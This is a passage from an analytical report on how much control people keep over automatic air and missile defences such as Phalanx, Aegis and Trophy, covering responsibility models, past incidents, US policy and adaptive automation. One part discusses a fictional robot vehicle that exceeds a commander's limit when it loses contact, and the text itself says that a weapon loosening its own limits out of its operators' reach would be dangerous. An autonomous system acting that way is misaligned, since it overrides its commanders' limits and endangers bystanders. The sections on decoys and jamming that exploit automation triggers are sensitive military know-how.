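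To apply the formula to weapons, Douer and Meyer assume a rational officer who knows how good the machine is and combines its label with their own evidence. They use sensitivity to measure how well the officer and the machine can each tell targets from other contacts. Sensitivity is the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two kinds of contact. If both kinds are equally common, a sensitivity of 1 gives about 69 per cent correct answers and a sensitivity of 2 gives about 84 per cent.

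| Machine's sensitivity compared with the officer's | Officer's share of responsibility |
|---|---|
| A third or less | Nearly 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice as high | Below 20% |
| More than three times as high | Close to 0 |

Required approval can therefore change few outcomes, because a rational officer agrees with a machine that performs better when disagreeing would usually be a mistake. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a person in the loop does not by itself give that person meaningful control. They also warn that the requirement may leave the person with legal blame and guilt for an outcome they barely influenced.

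These shares assume that the officer and the machine's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. If they disagree strongly, the officer overrules the machine more often. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the officer, the officer's share rises from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent if one side demands more than ten times as much evidence as the other before firing. An officer who considers shooting down an airliner far worse than the designers assumed can therefore have a real effect on the outcome, even though the machine is more sensitive.

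Approval and veto are equivalent only if the officer nearly always decides in time. The model gives the officer the same share under both, because in each case the officer sees the same information and has the final word, but it leaves out time. The earlier table shows that approval and veto have opposite results when the officer is late.

Time pressure also lowers the officer's share by making the check less thorough. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, sensitivity grows with the square root of the time spent checking. Suppose an officer with 40 seconds is as sensitive as the machine, which needs only one second. With ten seconds, a quarter of the time, the officer is half as sensitive as the machine, and the officer's share drops from at least 40 per cent to about 20, even though the officer's authority and the machine have not changed.

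Douer and Meyer also assume that the officer's evidence is independent of the machine's, as when a person looks at a camera picture and the machine uses radar. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent evidence. A force that wants approvals to matter under moderate time pressure has to provide such evidence, for example through a camera, a feed of flight plans or a voice link to the air controllers, and put it where the officer can check it within the veto window.

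## High time pressure: the machine carries out the whole engagement

An officer needs several seconds to compare a machine's label with other evidence. When the whole engagement lasts only a few seconds, a veto window would be too short to be useful, so the machine has to carry out every step from detection to ceasing fire. People still make important decisions, but only before the threat appears or after the first shot.

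### From detection to ceasing fire

The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. It combines two radars, a computer and a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on one mount, and the C-RAM gun that protects bases is its land version. In automatic mode, Phalanx performs all six steps of the kill chain without a person:

| Step | What the gun does | What people settle beforehand |
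|---|---|---|
| Find | The search radar looks for approaching objects | When to switch the gun on |
| Fix | The computer checks the object's speed and course, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship | The speeds that count as a threat |
| Track | A second radar locks on and follows the object | Nothing |
| Target | The computer picks the most dangerous object and works out when to open fire | Automatic mode, and directions in which the gun may not fire |
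| Engage | The gun fires while the radar measures how far the bullets pass from the target and corrects the aim | Nothing |
| Assess | The computer judges whether the object is still a threat, stops firing and searches again | The rule for when a threat has ended |

The gun's computer identifies targets only by measuring how objects move. It does not check for the identification signal that friendly aircraft send, so a friendly aircraft that flies fast enough towards the ship meets the same criteria as a missile.

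In a second mode, the computer does the same work but waits for an operator to fire. Whether the operator has time depends on the missile. Suppose the search radar detects a missile at 6 km, the second radar takes two seconds to lock on, and the first bullets, averaging 1,000 m/s, must reach the missile when it is 1,500 m from the ship. After lock-on, the operator has 11.5 seconds to approve the shot if the missile flies at 300 m/s, and 1.5 seconds if it flies at 900 m/s. With the response times assumed earlier for an air defence officer, which have a median of eight seconds, about 77 per cent of approvals would arrive in time for the slower missile and practically none for the faster one. Automatic fire is therefore necessary only against some missiles, though it also makes the ship safer against others.

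The gun also has little time to fire. At 4,500 rounds a minute, it can fire about 250 rounds at the slower missile as it flies from 1,500 m to 500 m, but only about 83 at the faster one.

The Aegis system on American cruisers and destroyers can also engage automatically, but with missiles that fly much farther. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes four modes. In manual mode, people carry out the engagement. Two intermediate modes automate more of the preparation but leave the launch to a person. In the fourth, "Auto-Special", the ship fires at anything that matches rules the crew has entered, unless someone stops it. The rules can specify an object's speed, height, direction and distance. A separate switch blocks all launches in every mode.

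The longer range makes the rules for automatic fire more important. A gun that reaches 1.5 km covers about 7 square kilometres around the ship, while a missile that reaches 50 km covers about 7,850. Few airliners come within 1.5 km of a warship at low altitude, but several may be within 50 km of one in the Persian Gulf. Crews can make up for the longer range by writing narrower rules, such as limiting automatic fire to very fast objects on a collision course.

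Active protection systems on vehicles have the least time. Israel's Trophy uses radars on the sides of a tank to detect an incoming rocket or missile, calculates whether it will hit, and fires a burst of metal fragments at it if so. The crew takes no part in these steps. Trophy reportedly reacts in under 100 milliseconds, so it can respond in the half second before a grenade arrives, but a person has no time to judge whether a warning is real.

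### The decisions people make in advance

Somebody has to switch the system on. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Leaving the gun in automatic mode all the time would avoid that failure, but it would also expose every passing aircraft to a mistaken shot. Counting only lives, a captain should switch the gun to automatic if:

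chance of an attack × lives the gun would save > chance of a wrong shot × lives it would cost

Suppose, hypothetically, that the gun in automatic mode fires wrongly once in 10,000 hours and would save 30 lives in an attack. If a wrong shot kills two aircrew, automatic mode saves more lives than it takes when attacks come more often than once in 150,000 hours, or about 17 years. If a wrong shot kills 200 airline passengers, attacks have to come more often than once in 1,500 hours, or about two months. It can therefore make sense to keep the same gun in automatic mode on the open sea and on standby near an airport.

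People also define what the machine may shoot at and where. A narrow speed range excludes most aircraft, and a no-fire sector protects a neighbouring ship or, at a base on land, a hospital. The hospital's sector stays accurate because the hospital doesn't move, but a ship's sector can go out of date quickly. A ship 3 km away that crosses the line of sight at 15 m/s (about 30 knots) moves through 17 degrees a minute, so it leaves a sector 10 degrees wide in about 35 seconds. Unless the system updates the sector from the other ship's position, the crew has to choose between a sector so wide that missiles can come through it and a narrower one that the ship soon leaves.

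A time limit reduces the number of harmless objects the machine could misjudge. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires tests and training to give enough confidence that a system will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. The directive leaves the specific limits to commanders and designers.

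An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues that people exercise judgement when they authorise force, before anyone deploys a weapon. It says that talk of keeping people in "the loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. A missile that nobody can recall after launch does lack such oversight. But whoever fires a conventional missile usually has a particular target in mind, whereas the officer who switches Phalanx to automatic approves a description of targets and learns which objects fit it only when the gun fires.

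Monitoring remains useful, mainly for stopping later shots. An officer who is already watching might prevent the first burst if the gun swings towards a slow helicopter. Against a fast object, the officer can stop the gun from firing again, keep it from turning to another target, or switch it off. Someone therefore has to stay at the controls, with permission to act without asking the captain first.

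### "Meaningful human command"

Diplomats and scholars have long discussed whether people keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) identifies four elements that definitions of the term commonly share: operators have training and clear information; they can intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening; the system is predictable and reliable; and someone is accountable for it throughout its life.

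An automatic gun can satisfy three of these, but it doesn't leave time to intervene, at least for a single shot at a fast missile. Hepworth and colleagues think that direct control loses the speed that forces buy such machines for, and that it may be impossible when the enemy jams communications. They instead propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine works out how to carry out the task. A junior officer does much the same under mission command, where subordinates are told what to achieve but not how.

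One example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for permission, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

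This outcome makes sense for an ambulance, because stopping could kill the patient, but it would be dangerous for a weapon. A gun that widened its own sector or speed range whenever it lost contact with its officer would be loosening its limits when nobody could correct it. The American directive instead requires a system that cannot stay within its constraints to stop or ask. The proposal could still apply to weapons if the commander marked some limits as absolute, but the example does not show how a machine would distinguish those from limits it may exceed for the sake of the mission.

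Phalanx also cannot follow a commander's intent in the way the proposal requires. A captain may intend to protect the ship without endangering civil aircraft, but the gun has settings only for speeds, sectors and modes. Someone has to translate the intent into those settings, and any part that the settings can't express is lost. An earlier version of the idea fits such weapons better. According to Hepworth and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave for their own medical care. The directives would authorise well-bounded actions for a range of foreseeable situations.

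The 2026 proposal by Hepworth and colleagues also moves accountability from the individual operator to the team. This suits automatic fire because it would be unfair to blame a sailor for failing to stop a shot in one and a half seconds. A force could support this change by recording who chose each limit, who approved it and what they knew about local air traffic. Without that record, shared accountability could mean that nobody answers for a bad setting. Hepworth and colleagues support their proposal with an argument and an invented story, so they have not yet shown that commanders can set limits well enough to make later control unnecessary.

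### Missiles are easier to recognise than drones

Automatic fire works best where few harmless objects resemble the target. Hardly anything except a missile flies at 300 m/s, a few metres above the sea, straight at a warship. A fixed site also helps, because its defenders can map the normal air routes, learn which hills produce false echoes and choose where the bullets will fall. Land-based C-RAM guns fire shells that self-destruct in the air so fewer reach the ground intact.

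These conditions hold less well for drones. An Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone flies at about 50 m/s, as do many light aircraft and helicopters, and some smaller drones are no faster than birds. Suppose 500 harmless objects pass a base every day. If the rules for identifying missiles wrongly match one in 100,000 of them, the gun fires at a harmless object about once every 200 days. If the broader rules for drones wrongly match one in 1,000, the gun fires at a harmless object about once every two days.

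A slow drone also gives people more time. At 50 m/s, it takes 100 seconds to cover 5 km, long enough for an officer to look at a camera image and approve a shot. The case for full automation against drones therefore rests mostly on the risk that a large raid will saturate the defenses. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. That is an average of 171 drones a day over the whole country.

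An attacker can also use decoys to exhaust the defence. Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for roughly 20 seconds of firing. If the gun fires 250 rounds at each target, six decoys use up nearly all of them, and the crew needs minutes to reload. A person might recognise the decoys and save ammunition, but only if the decoys look different from real missiles on the available sensors.

In January 2024, US officials told CNN that the destroyer USS *Gravely* had used Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that the Houthis had fired from Yemen. The missile came within about a mile of the ship, so at 300 m/s it would have been about five seconds away. The interception shows that the gun can work as a last layer after longer-range defences have failed, but not that automatic mode was necessary, because an operator can also fire the gun. Trophy, which made its first combat interception near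 Gaza in 2011, does need to be automatic, because no operator could react in time.

### What has gone wrong

In February 1983, the frigate USS *Antrim* fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise. The gun hit the drone, but wreckage skipped across the water into the ship and started a fire, killing a civilian instructor. Every step of the automatic engagement had worked, but intercepting the drone at very short range was itself dangerous. A faster decision would have helped only if it had let the gun hit the drone farther away.

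In October 1989, USS *El Paso* hit a target drone in an exercise. As the drone fell, the ship's Phalanx gun treated it as still a threat and fired again. Some of the bullets hit the bridge of another American ship, the *Iwo Jima*, killing one person and injuring another. The mistake was in the last step of the kill chain, judging whether the target was still dangerous. The computer also didn't account for what lay behind the target. A no-fire sector could have kept the gun from firing toward the *Iwo Jima* if it had been updated with that ship's position.

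On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq launched Silkworm missiles towards American and British ships. The battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, although nobody died. Testing each system on its own would not have revealed that one ship's chaff could become a false target for another ship's Phalanx.

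In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft with its Phalanx gun during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing the target the gun was supposed to hit. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators blamed an officer for ordering the gun to fire before the aircraft had left the danger area. The accident was therefore partly a failure of the limits set in advance, on which automatic fire depends.

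These four incidents cannot give a failure rate, because there are no public figures for the hours these guns have spent in automatic mode or for the mistakes that caused no damage. Three of the four happened in exercises, where the operators knew a target was coming and had arranged the surroundings for safety. The 83.5 per cent success rate in the 2020 simulation measured only speed, so all four engagements could have counted as successes there.

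### One mistake many times over

People make mistakes too, but different officers tend to make different ones, whereas identical machines repeat the same mistake. Suppose a fleet fights 100 engagements, each with a 1 per cent chance of an error. If the errors are independent, the fleet should expect one, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3 per cent. If instead there is a 1 per cent chance that all the ships share a fault that ruins every engagement, the expected number is still one, but the fleet has a 1 per cent chance of 100 errors and otherwise has none.

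The shared fault is also harder to find by testing. A thousand successful trials against the same few targets give little evidence of how the machine will respond to an object that was never among them. An enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it repeatedly. In its review of the American directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the causes of failure that the directive recognises, including jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), coding errors and unanticipated situations.

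A supervisor can limit the damage but may not notice a mistake until the system has fired several times. If a system fires at a new target every five seconds and the supervisor takes 18 seconds to recognise that the first shot was wrong, it will have fired at four targets. Making the machine pause for approval after every second engagement would reduce this to two, but in a real raid the pause could let the third missile through.

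In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (2021), Cruz, Hoopes and three other students at the Naval Postgraduate School studied how such faults could arise in air and missile defence that uses machine learning. They divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, and looked for hazards in each step. They then applied a risk management method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to three scenarios.

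The ship self-defence scenario is the closest to Phalanx and Aegis. The students drew one tree of possible failures for an incoming hostile attack and another for an attack on something that is not hostile, and linked both to training data. Faulty or outdated data can therefore cause the same system to miss a hostile attack or to fire on something that is not hostile. Making the software quicker to fire would reduce the first error but could increase the second, whereas better data could reduce both.

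The ballistic missile scenario concerned operators who trust the system too little. An officer who distrusts an automatic defence may switch it off just before it is needed, a less familiar danger than automation bias. The third scenario, area defence, dealt with a conflict between strategic and local priorities. The study also describes a case in which two AI systems disagree, one chooses the wrong action, and a threat hits friendly forces. Connecting more automatic defences can therefore add failures that none would have alone.

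Cruz and colleagues graded the failures as low, moderate or high risk and assigned countermeasures to different stages of a system's development. They based the scenarios partly on their own experience; two worked for the Missile Defense Agency and one was a Marine officer. The study is useful as a list of what to test, but its grades are expert judgements, so a commander cannot use them to estimate how often an automatic defence would shoot at the wrong object.

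### What US policy allows

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition, although Hepworth and colleagues think it would be hard to name a successfully deployed "fully autonomous" weapon. They seem to mean machines that roam widely for long periods.

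Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit such weapons. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it usually requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before a force receives it. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from this review. The glossary describes operator-supervised systems as those whose operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

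The exemption dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision widened it in some ways. The U.S. Department of Defense changed the text as follows:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Permitted targets | Any except people | "Materiel" targets |
| Bases | Static defence of staffed bases | The same, including from weapons located elsewhere |
| Ships and vehicles with people on board | Weapons on board | Weapons on board or connected by a network |
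| Uncrewed ships and vehicles | Not included | Included if deployed on operations |

The word "materiel" rules out selecting people as targets, but a crewed aircraft is also materiel, so the people in a misidentified aircraft depend on the target rules and the supervisor for protection. The exemption now also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from other equipment. An analyst named Kallenborn said in Breaking Defense that this addition made armed robots easier to develop, because such weapons can avoid the senior review. The case for accepting a mistaken shot is weaker for these weapons because the vehicle they defend has no crew at risk.

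Exempt systems still need realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, legal review, trained operators, and controls that show clearly what the system will do next. Such controls address the confusion that led a Patriot battery to fire when its officers had only ordered it to get ready. Even with these safeguards, nobody can stop Trophy's first shot, although an operator can stop Phalanx from firing at a second target. If a single shot could cause unacceptable damage, a supervisor who can intervene only afterwards does not meet the definition.

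Officials have misunderstood the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes Col. Marc Pelini, who worked on defence against drones, as saying in 2021 that department policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS said he was "simply wrong". A force that wrongly believes this may reject automatic defence where it is needed. It may also neglect the actual rules because it assumes a person will catch every error.

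### Changes in 2026

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported that a Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The update was due in early September, but the department does not appear to have published it by mid-November.

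Two proposals for the revision concern definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing terms, on which there is little agreement. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, even if it runs far from them. This matters for networked defence because, if a computer ashore selects targets for a ship's gun, testing the gun alone will not reveal errors in the choice of target.

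Other policies have already moved towards more automation. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

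That assurance is hard to reconcile with automatic point defence, unless "critical operational decisions" means switching the system on and excludes individual shots. The doctrine also covers targeting in general, where people often have hours to decide. The record of Phalanx and Trophy supports automatic fire at a few kinds of fast object close to the defender. It provides much less support for letting software begin attacks on buildings or people, which can't be identified as threats by a flight path toward the defender.

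Hegseth has also tried to speed up the delivery of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum he signed on 28 September. Under the memorandum, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once officials have the information they need, approvers must treat delay itself as a risk, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The department said the rules for using these weapons had not changed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

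An automatic weapon's safety depends as much on its surroundings as on the equipment, so a second review for a new site may not be a needless duplicate of the first. A gun that passed its tests at an isolated desert base may later be used near a city, where police helicopters, private aircraft and hobbyists' drones fly. If reviewers treat the two sites as the same use, nobody may check whether the target rules still separate attackers from everything else in the sky.

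## Changing the degree of automation during an operation

An eight-hour watch on a warship may contain two minutes of attack. If the crew keeps automation at the level the attack requires for the whole watch, every aircraft that passes in the other 478 minutes flies near a defence that can fire on its own. People will have too much to do by hand when the missiles arrive if the crew instead keeps the level suited to the quiet hours. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) describes a similar problem with attention. Information may overwhelm a crew in intense periods, and in slack periods the crew may not build up enough understanding to step in when it has to.

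Adaptive automation is meant to avoid both problems by changing how much is automated during the operation. In a report for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins define it as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor performance or high workload.

The degree of automation can change for individual contacts rather than for the whole ship at once. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski) describes a design that moves contacts between the officer and the machine. The officer might keep ten ambiguous contacts and leave thirty routine ones to the machine. The machine continuously assesses every contact, including those the officer is handling, so it is ready to take over any of them. At the lowest setting, it shows its assessments only on request. At the next, it also points out where they differ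 from the officer's. At higher settings, it either acts and announces what it is doing so that the officer can intervene, or acts alone.

### What can trigger a change

| Trigger | What it measures | How it can be wrong | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining time | How soon a contact reaches the ship or a weapon's minimum range | The contact may turn or speed up | Fly aircraft at the ship and turn away |
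| Number of targets | How much work is waiting | Ten airliners on a known route take less work than two unknown aircraft | Send decoys or create false radar echoes |
| Operator workload | How close the officer is to falling behind | Strain and performance may not match | Send many ambiguous contacts |
| Loss of communications | Whether a link works | A broken radio looks like jamming | Jam the link |
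| Commander's order | What the commander expects | The order may come late or rest on bad intelligence | Plant a false warning of attack |

De Greef and Arciszewski use distance as a substitute for remaining time. Their system reacts when, for example, an unidentified contact crosses a set range. The substitute is rough, because a contact 37 km away arrives in 41 seconds at 900 m/s but takes more than ten minutes at 60 m/s. Dividing distance by closing speed gives a better estimate, but an attacker can approach slowly and then accelerate. If an attacker is 20 km away and closing at 200 m/s, the ship appears to have 100 seconds. If the attacker then triples its speed, the ship has only about 33.

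Workload is the hardest of the five to measure. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that bodily signs such as heart rate change only after the load has risen, and that a high reading may come from someone who is coping by trying harder. In an earlier paper, they noted that no study of such triggers had reported using them in operational command and control.

One proposed method for changing the degree of automation combines the number and type of contacts with two measures of performance: how often the officer's assessment differs from the machine's, and how quickly the officer responds when the system points out a difference. But an officer may disagree because the machine is wrong, so a system that treats every disagreement as a sign of overload could take contacts away from the person who is correcting its mistakes.

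Losing a communications link is a poor reason to give a machine more authority to fire. A ship's crew can still make decisions without headquarters, but an uncrewed boat has no one aboard to decide, so its designers have to choose what it does when the signal stops. If it switches to automatic fire, an enemy can trigger that mode near a fishing fleet by jamming the signal. If it stops firing, an enemy can use jamming to disarm it.

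Every automatic trigger lets the enemy influence the defender's level of automation. This is less dangerous if the triggers that are easiest to fake, such as the number of contacts, can automate only sorting and tracking.

### Inagaki's aborted take-off

The principle that a person should always have the final say fails if the person can't answer in time. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki tests this principle on a decision that airline pilots have to make within a second or two, when an aircraft loses an engine while accelerating along the runway. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, but take off and then make an emergency landing if it is above V1. The crew knows V1 in advance because it depends on things like the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway.

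The pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to close the throttles. In his model, Inagaki assumed that the sensor can give a false alert, that the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and that the loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. He compared the expected losses and found that the pilot should decide far below V1, while the computer should decide just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation.

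Whether the pilot or the computer should decide to stop a takeoff can depend on the plane's speed. Suppose that in 100 alerts, the pilot wrongly stops for five and hesitates over another 20, while a computer that obeys every alert wrongly stops for ten. Far below V1, hesitation does little harm, so the pilot makes five harmful mistakes and the computer makes ten. Close to V1, a late stop may run the plane off the end of the runway, so the hesitations count too, and the pilot makes 25 harmful mistakes to the computer's ten.

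Better displays help but may not be enough. A pilot who sees the message "engine failure" should abort the takeoff below V1, the decision speed, and continue above it, so Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In a later experiment, he and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with this display alone than when authority could shift between pilot and computer.

The argument is harder to apply to weapons. If the same numbers described contacts that might be attacking, the machine would fire at ten harmless ones, while the officer would fire at five harmless ones and respond too late to 20 attackers. If a wrong shot is more than four times as bad as a late one, the officer does better even at the last moment. Inagaki's computer also protects the people on board the aircraft whose pilot it overrides, whereas a weapon puts other people at risk. An enemy may try to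 fool a weapon's sensors, but nobody is trying to fool an engine sensor, and engineers can estimate its false alarm rate from ordinary flights. Crews also can't calculate a V1 for an attack beforehand, as pilots can for a takeoff.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that machine-initiated changes in automation are also justified in driving, and stress that authority and responsibility are connected. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues for prohibiting weapons with no person in or on the loop, but accepts that some supervised weapons may be morally permissible under strict conditions. Inagaki's result is compatible with Miller's view. It shows that always leaving authority with the human can lead to deaths in some situations, but it doesn't show whether a given weapon is accurate enough to be given that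 authority.

### The Dutch naval experiments

De Greef and Arciszewski report two experiments. In the first, 18 university students monitored and identified contacts within about 70 km of a simulated warship and defended it against attackers. They worked through three scenarios, with 9, 19 and 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. Every 100 seconds they rated their workload from 1 to 5, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. Because the total number of contacts and the number of hostile ones rose together, the experiment doesn't show which affected workload more.

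The participants in the second experiment were four warfare officers and four of their assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience. After a day of instruction and practice, each worked alone at a console with four touch screens, identifying contacts, defending the ship, steering it and directing a helicopter. The scenarios lasted about 20 minutes. Two involved fairly traditional naval warfare, and two involved smuggling among civilian traffic with a possible terrorist attack.

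The officers performed clearly better with adaptive automation than without it, but did not report a lower workload or a different level of trust. A journal article on what appears to be the same trial, *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, reports that efficiency rose by 60 per cent overall and by 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects.

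The runs without adaptive help may be more useful to a designer. In the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous contacts than the traditional ones, participants identified contacts more slowly and left more of them waiting, but rated their workload about the same. De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept their workload comfortable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something further out. One participant said that his rating should have been 5 for much of the time, because he had not finished the work. A system that relied on such people to report an overload would often respond too late.

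The trial had only eight participants, and part of the analysis seems to treat successive 80-second periods from the same person as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The adaptive mode also took over some of the officers' work, so a gain in efficiency is not surprising. Showing that switching itself was valuable would have required a third group with high automation throughout. The scenarios lasted 20 minutes and were all busy, so the trial provides little evidence about a quiet watch that suddenly turns into an attack.

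### Handing over and taking back

A machine can take control almost at once, but it may lack information the officer has. Suppose an officer has just radioed an unknown aircraft and given its pilot 30 seconds to turn away. Ten seconds later, the number of contacts passes a threshold and the machine takes over. If nobody entered the warning into the system, the machine may fire before the 30 seconds are up. To prevent this, the officer could keep control of that one contact, or the console could log the warning and block any shot at the aircraft until the deadline passes.

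Giving control back to a person takes longer. With invented times, the officer needs two seconds to notice the message, three to read what the machine is about to do, and five to look at each of four contacts, or 25 seconds in all. Deciding about one of them takes another eight. The machine should therefore hand over a contact only if:

time left for the contact > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide

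If the nearest missile leaves 20 seconds to respond, the machine should keep handling it and return control of the other three contacts to the officer. Handing over all four at once would leave the most urgent decision to someone who doesn't yet understand the situation.

It is difficult to check whether the officer has caught up. Pressing a button marked "I have control" does not show that the officer understands the situation. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, 2025) notes that many measures of situation awareness require the experimenter to pause the task and ask questions, which is impossible during an attack.

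Either handover can also leave people mistaken about who is doing what. Inagaki describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the computer was in a different mode and flew a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending nearly four times as fast as the pilots intended. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and then tried to land anyway. The pilot pushed the aircraft down while the autopilot pushed it up, and the aircraft crashed.

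The Patriot crew that gave a "ready" order in automatic mode made a similar mistake about what its system would do next. To prevent such mistakes, a display needs more than a label such as "AUTO" in the corner. For each contact, it should show who is responsible, what will happen if nobody acts, and when.

### Switching back and forth

If the system uses the same threshold to give control to the machine and to return it to the officer, small changes in the number of contacts can make control switch repeatedly. Suppose the system counts the contacts that need attention every ten seconds and gets 5, 6, 5, 7, 6, 5, 8, 7, 5, 6, 4 and 3. If the machine takes over at six and hands back below six, control changes eight times in less than two minutes. Between the first and last changes, the officer has control three times, for only ten seconds each, but needs 25 seconds to understand the situation.

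Separate thresholds prevent most of this switching. If the machine takes over at seven and hands back control only at four, the same counts produce two changes, and the machine is in control for only ten seconds longer. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to stop a boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. The thresholds can also be based on time. For example, the machine could take over a contact when less than 20 seconds remain and return it only when more than 60 seconds remain.

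Switching between manual and automatic control too often can disrupt performance. Inagaki cites a study that found this in a tracking task, where control alternated every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The model that Giele, Mioch and colleagues present in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* accounts for the coordination a switch requires, so a small benefit may not justify a change.

An enemy can also exploit the gap between the thresholds by keeping five decoys in the air, so that the count never falls to four and the machine stays in control indefinitely. The officer therefore needs a way to take contacts back early, and the system should prompt the officer for a new decision after a set time.

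### Who decides to switch

An officer who changes the level of automation by hand can use information the machine doesn't have, such as a phone call about a delayed airliner. But the officer is busiest when help is most needed. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who pointed out that anyone with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little help. The laboratory results that Inagaki reviews are mixed. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to automate. In another, leaving the choice to them worked less well when the workload could change suddenly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to turn the automation on when they should have.

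A machine that sets its own degree of automation avoids the delay but may surprise the officer, especially if its rule is complicated. Rules agreed in advance are a compromise, because people choose the conditions for a switch, test them and train with them, and the machine carries it out. Devitt's advance control directives follow the same principle. Such rules can go out of date, and an enemy who learns them can create the conditions that trigger a switch.

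*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for uncrewed naval vessels, shows how much the wording of these rules matters. It lets a crew decide before a mission which tasks a machine may do by itself and which need "human-approved execution". The crew can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission. But "human-approved" also covers an action that goes ahead when a visible countdown runs out. By the definitions used here, that is management by exception, and a distracted officer would "approve" a shot by doing nothing. Two naval experts tried separate designs for two levels of automation as time pressure increased, and neither level was better in every situation. The researchers then combined the levels, and two other experts evaluated the combined design. Their evaluations favoured different levels for different parts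 of the decision. This finding is useful to designers, but the concept still needs trials with crews.

A force could use different rules for different functions. The machine could take over tracking and sorting whenever the officer falls behind, because the officer can correct most mistakes there before anyone fires. The commander would first have to authorize automatic fire for a limited period, say 30 minutes, and for a particular sector and kind of target. During that period, the machine could take over any such contact that leaves too little time for a person to respond. If the period could run out during a raid, the console should warn the commander early enough to extend it.

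## Whether time pressure justifies automation

The usual argument for letting a machine fire without approval is that people are too slow. Set out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The threat sets a deadline.
2. People can't finish the engagement before the deadline.
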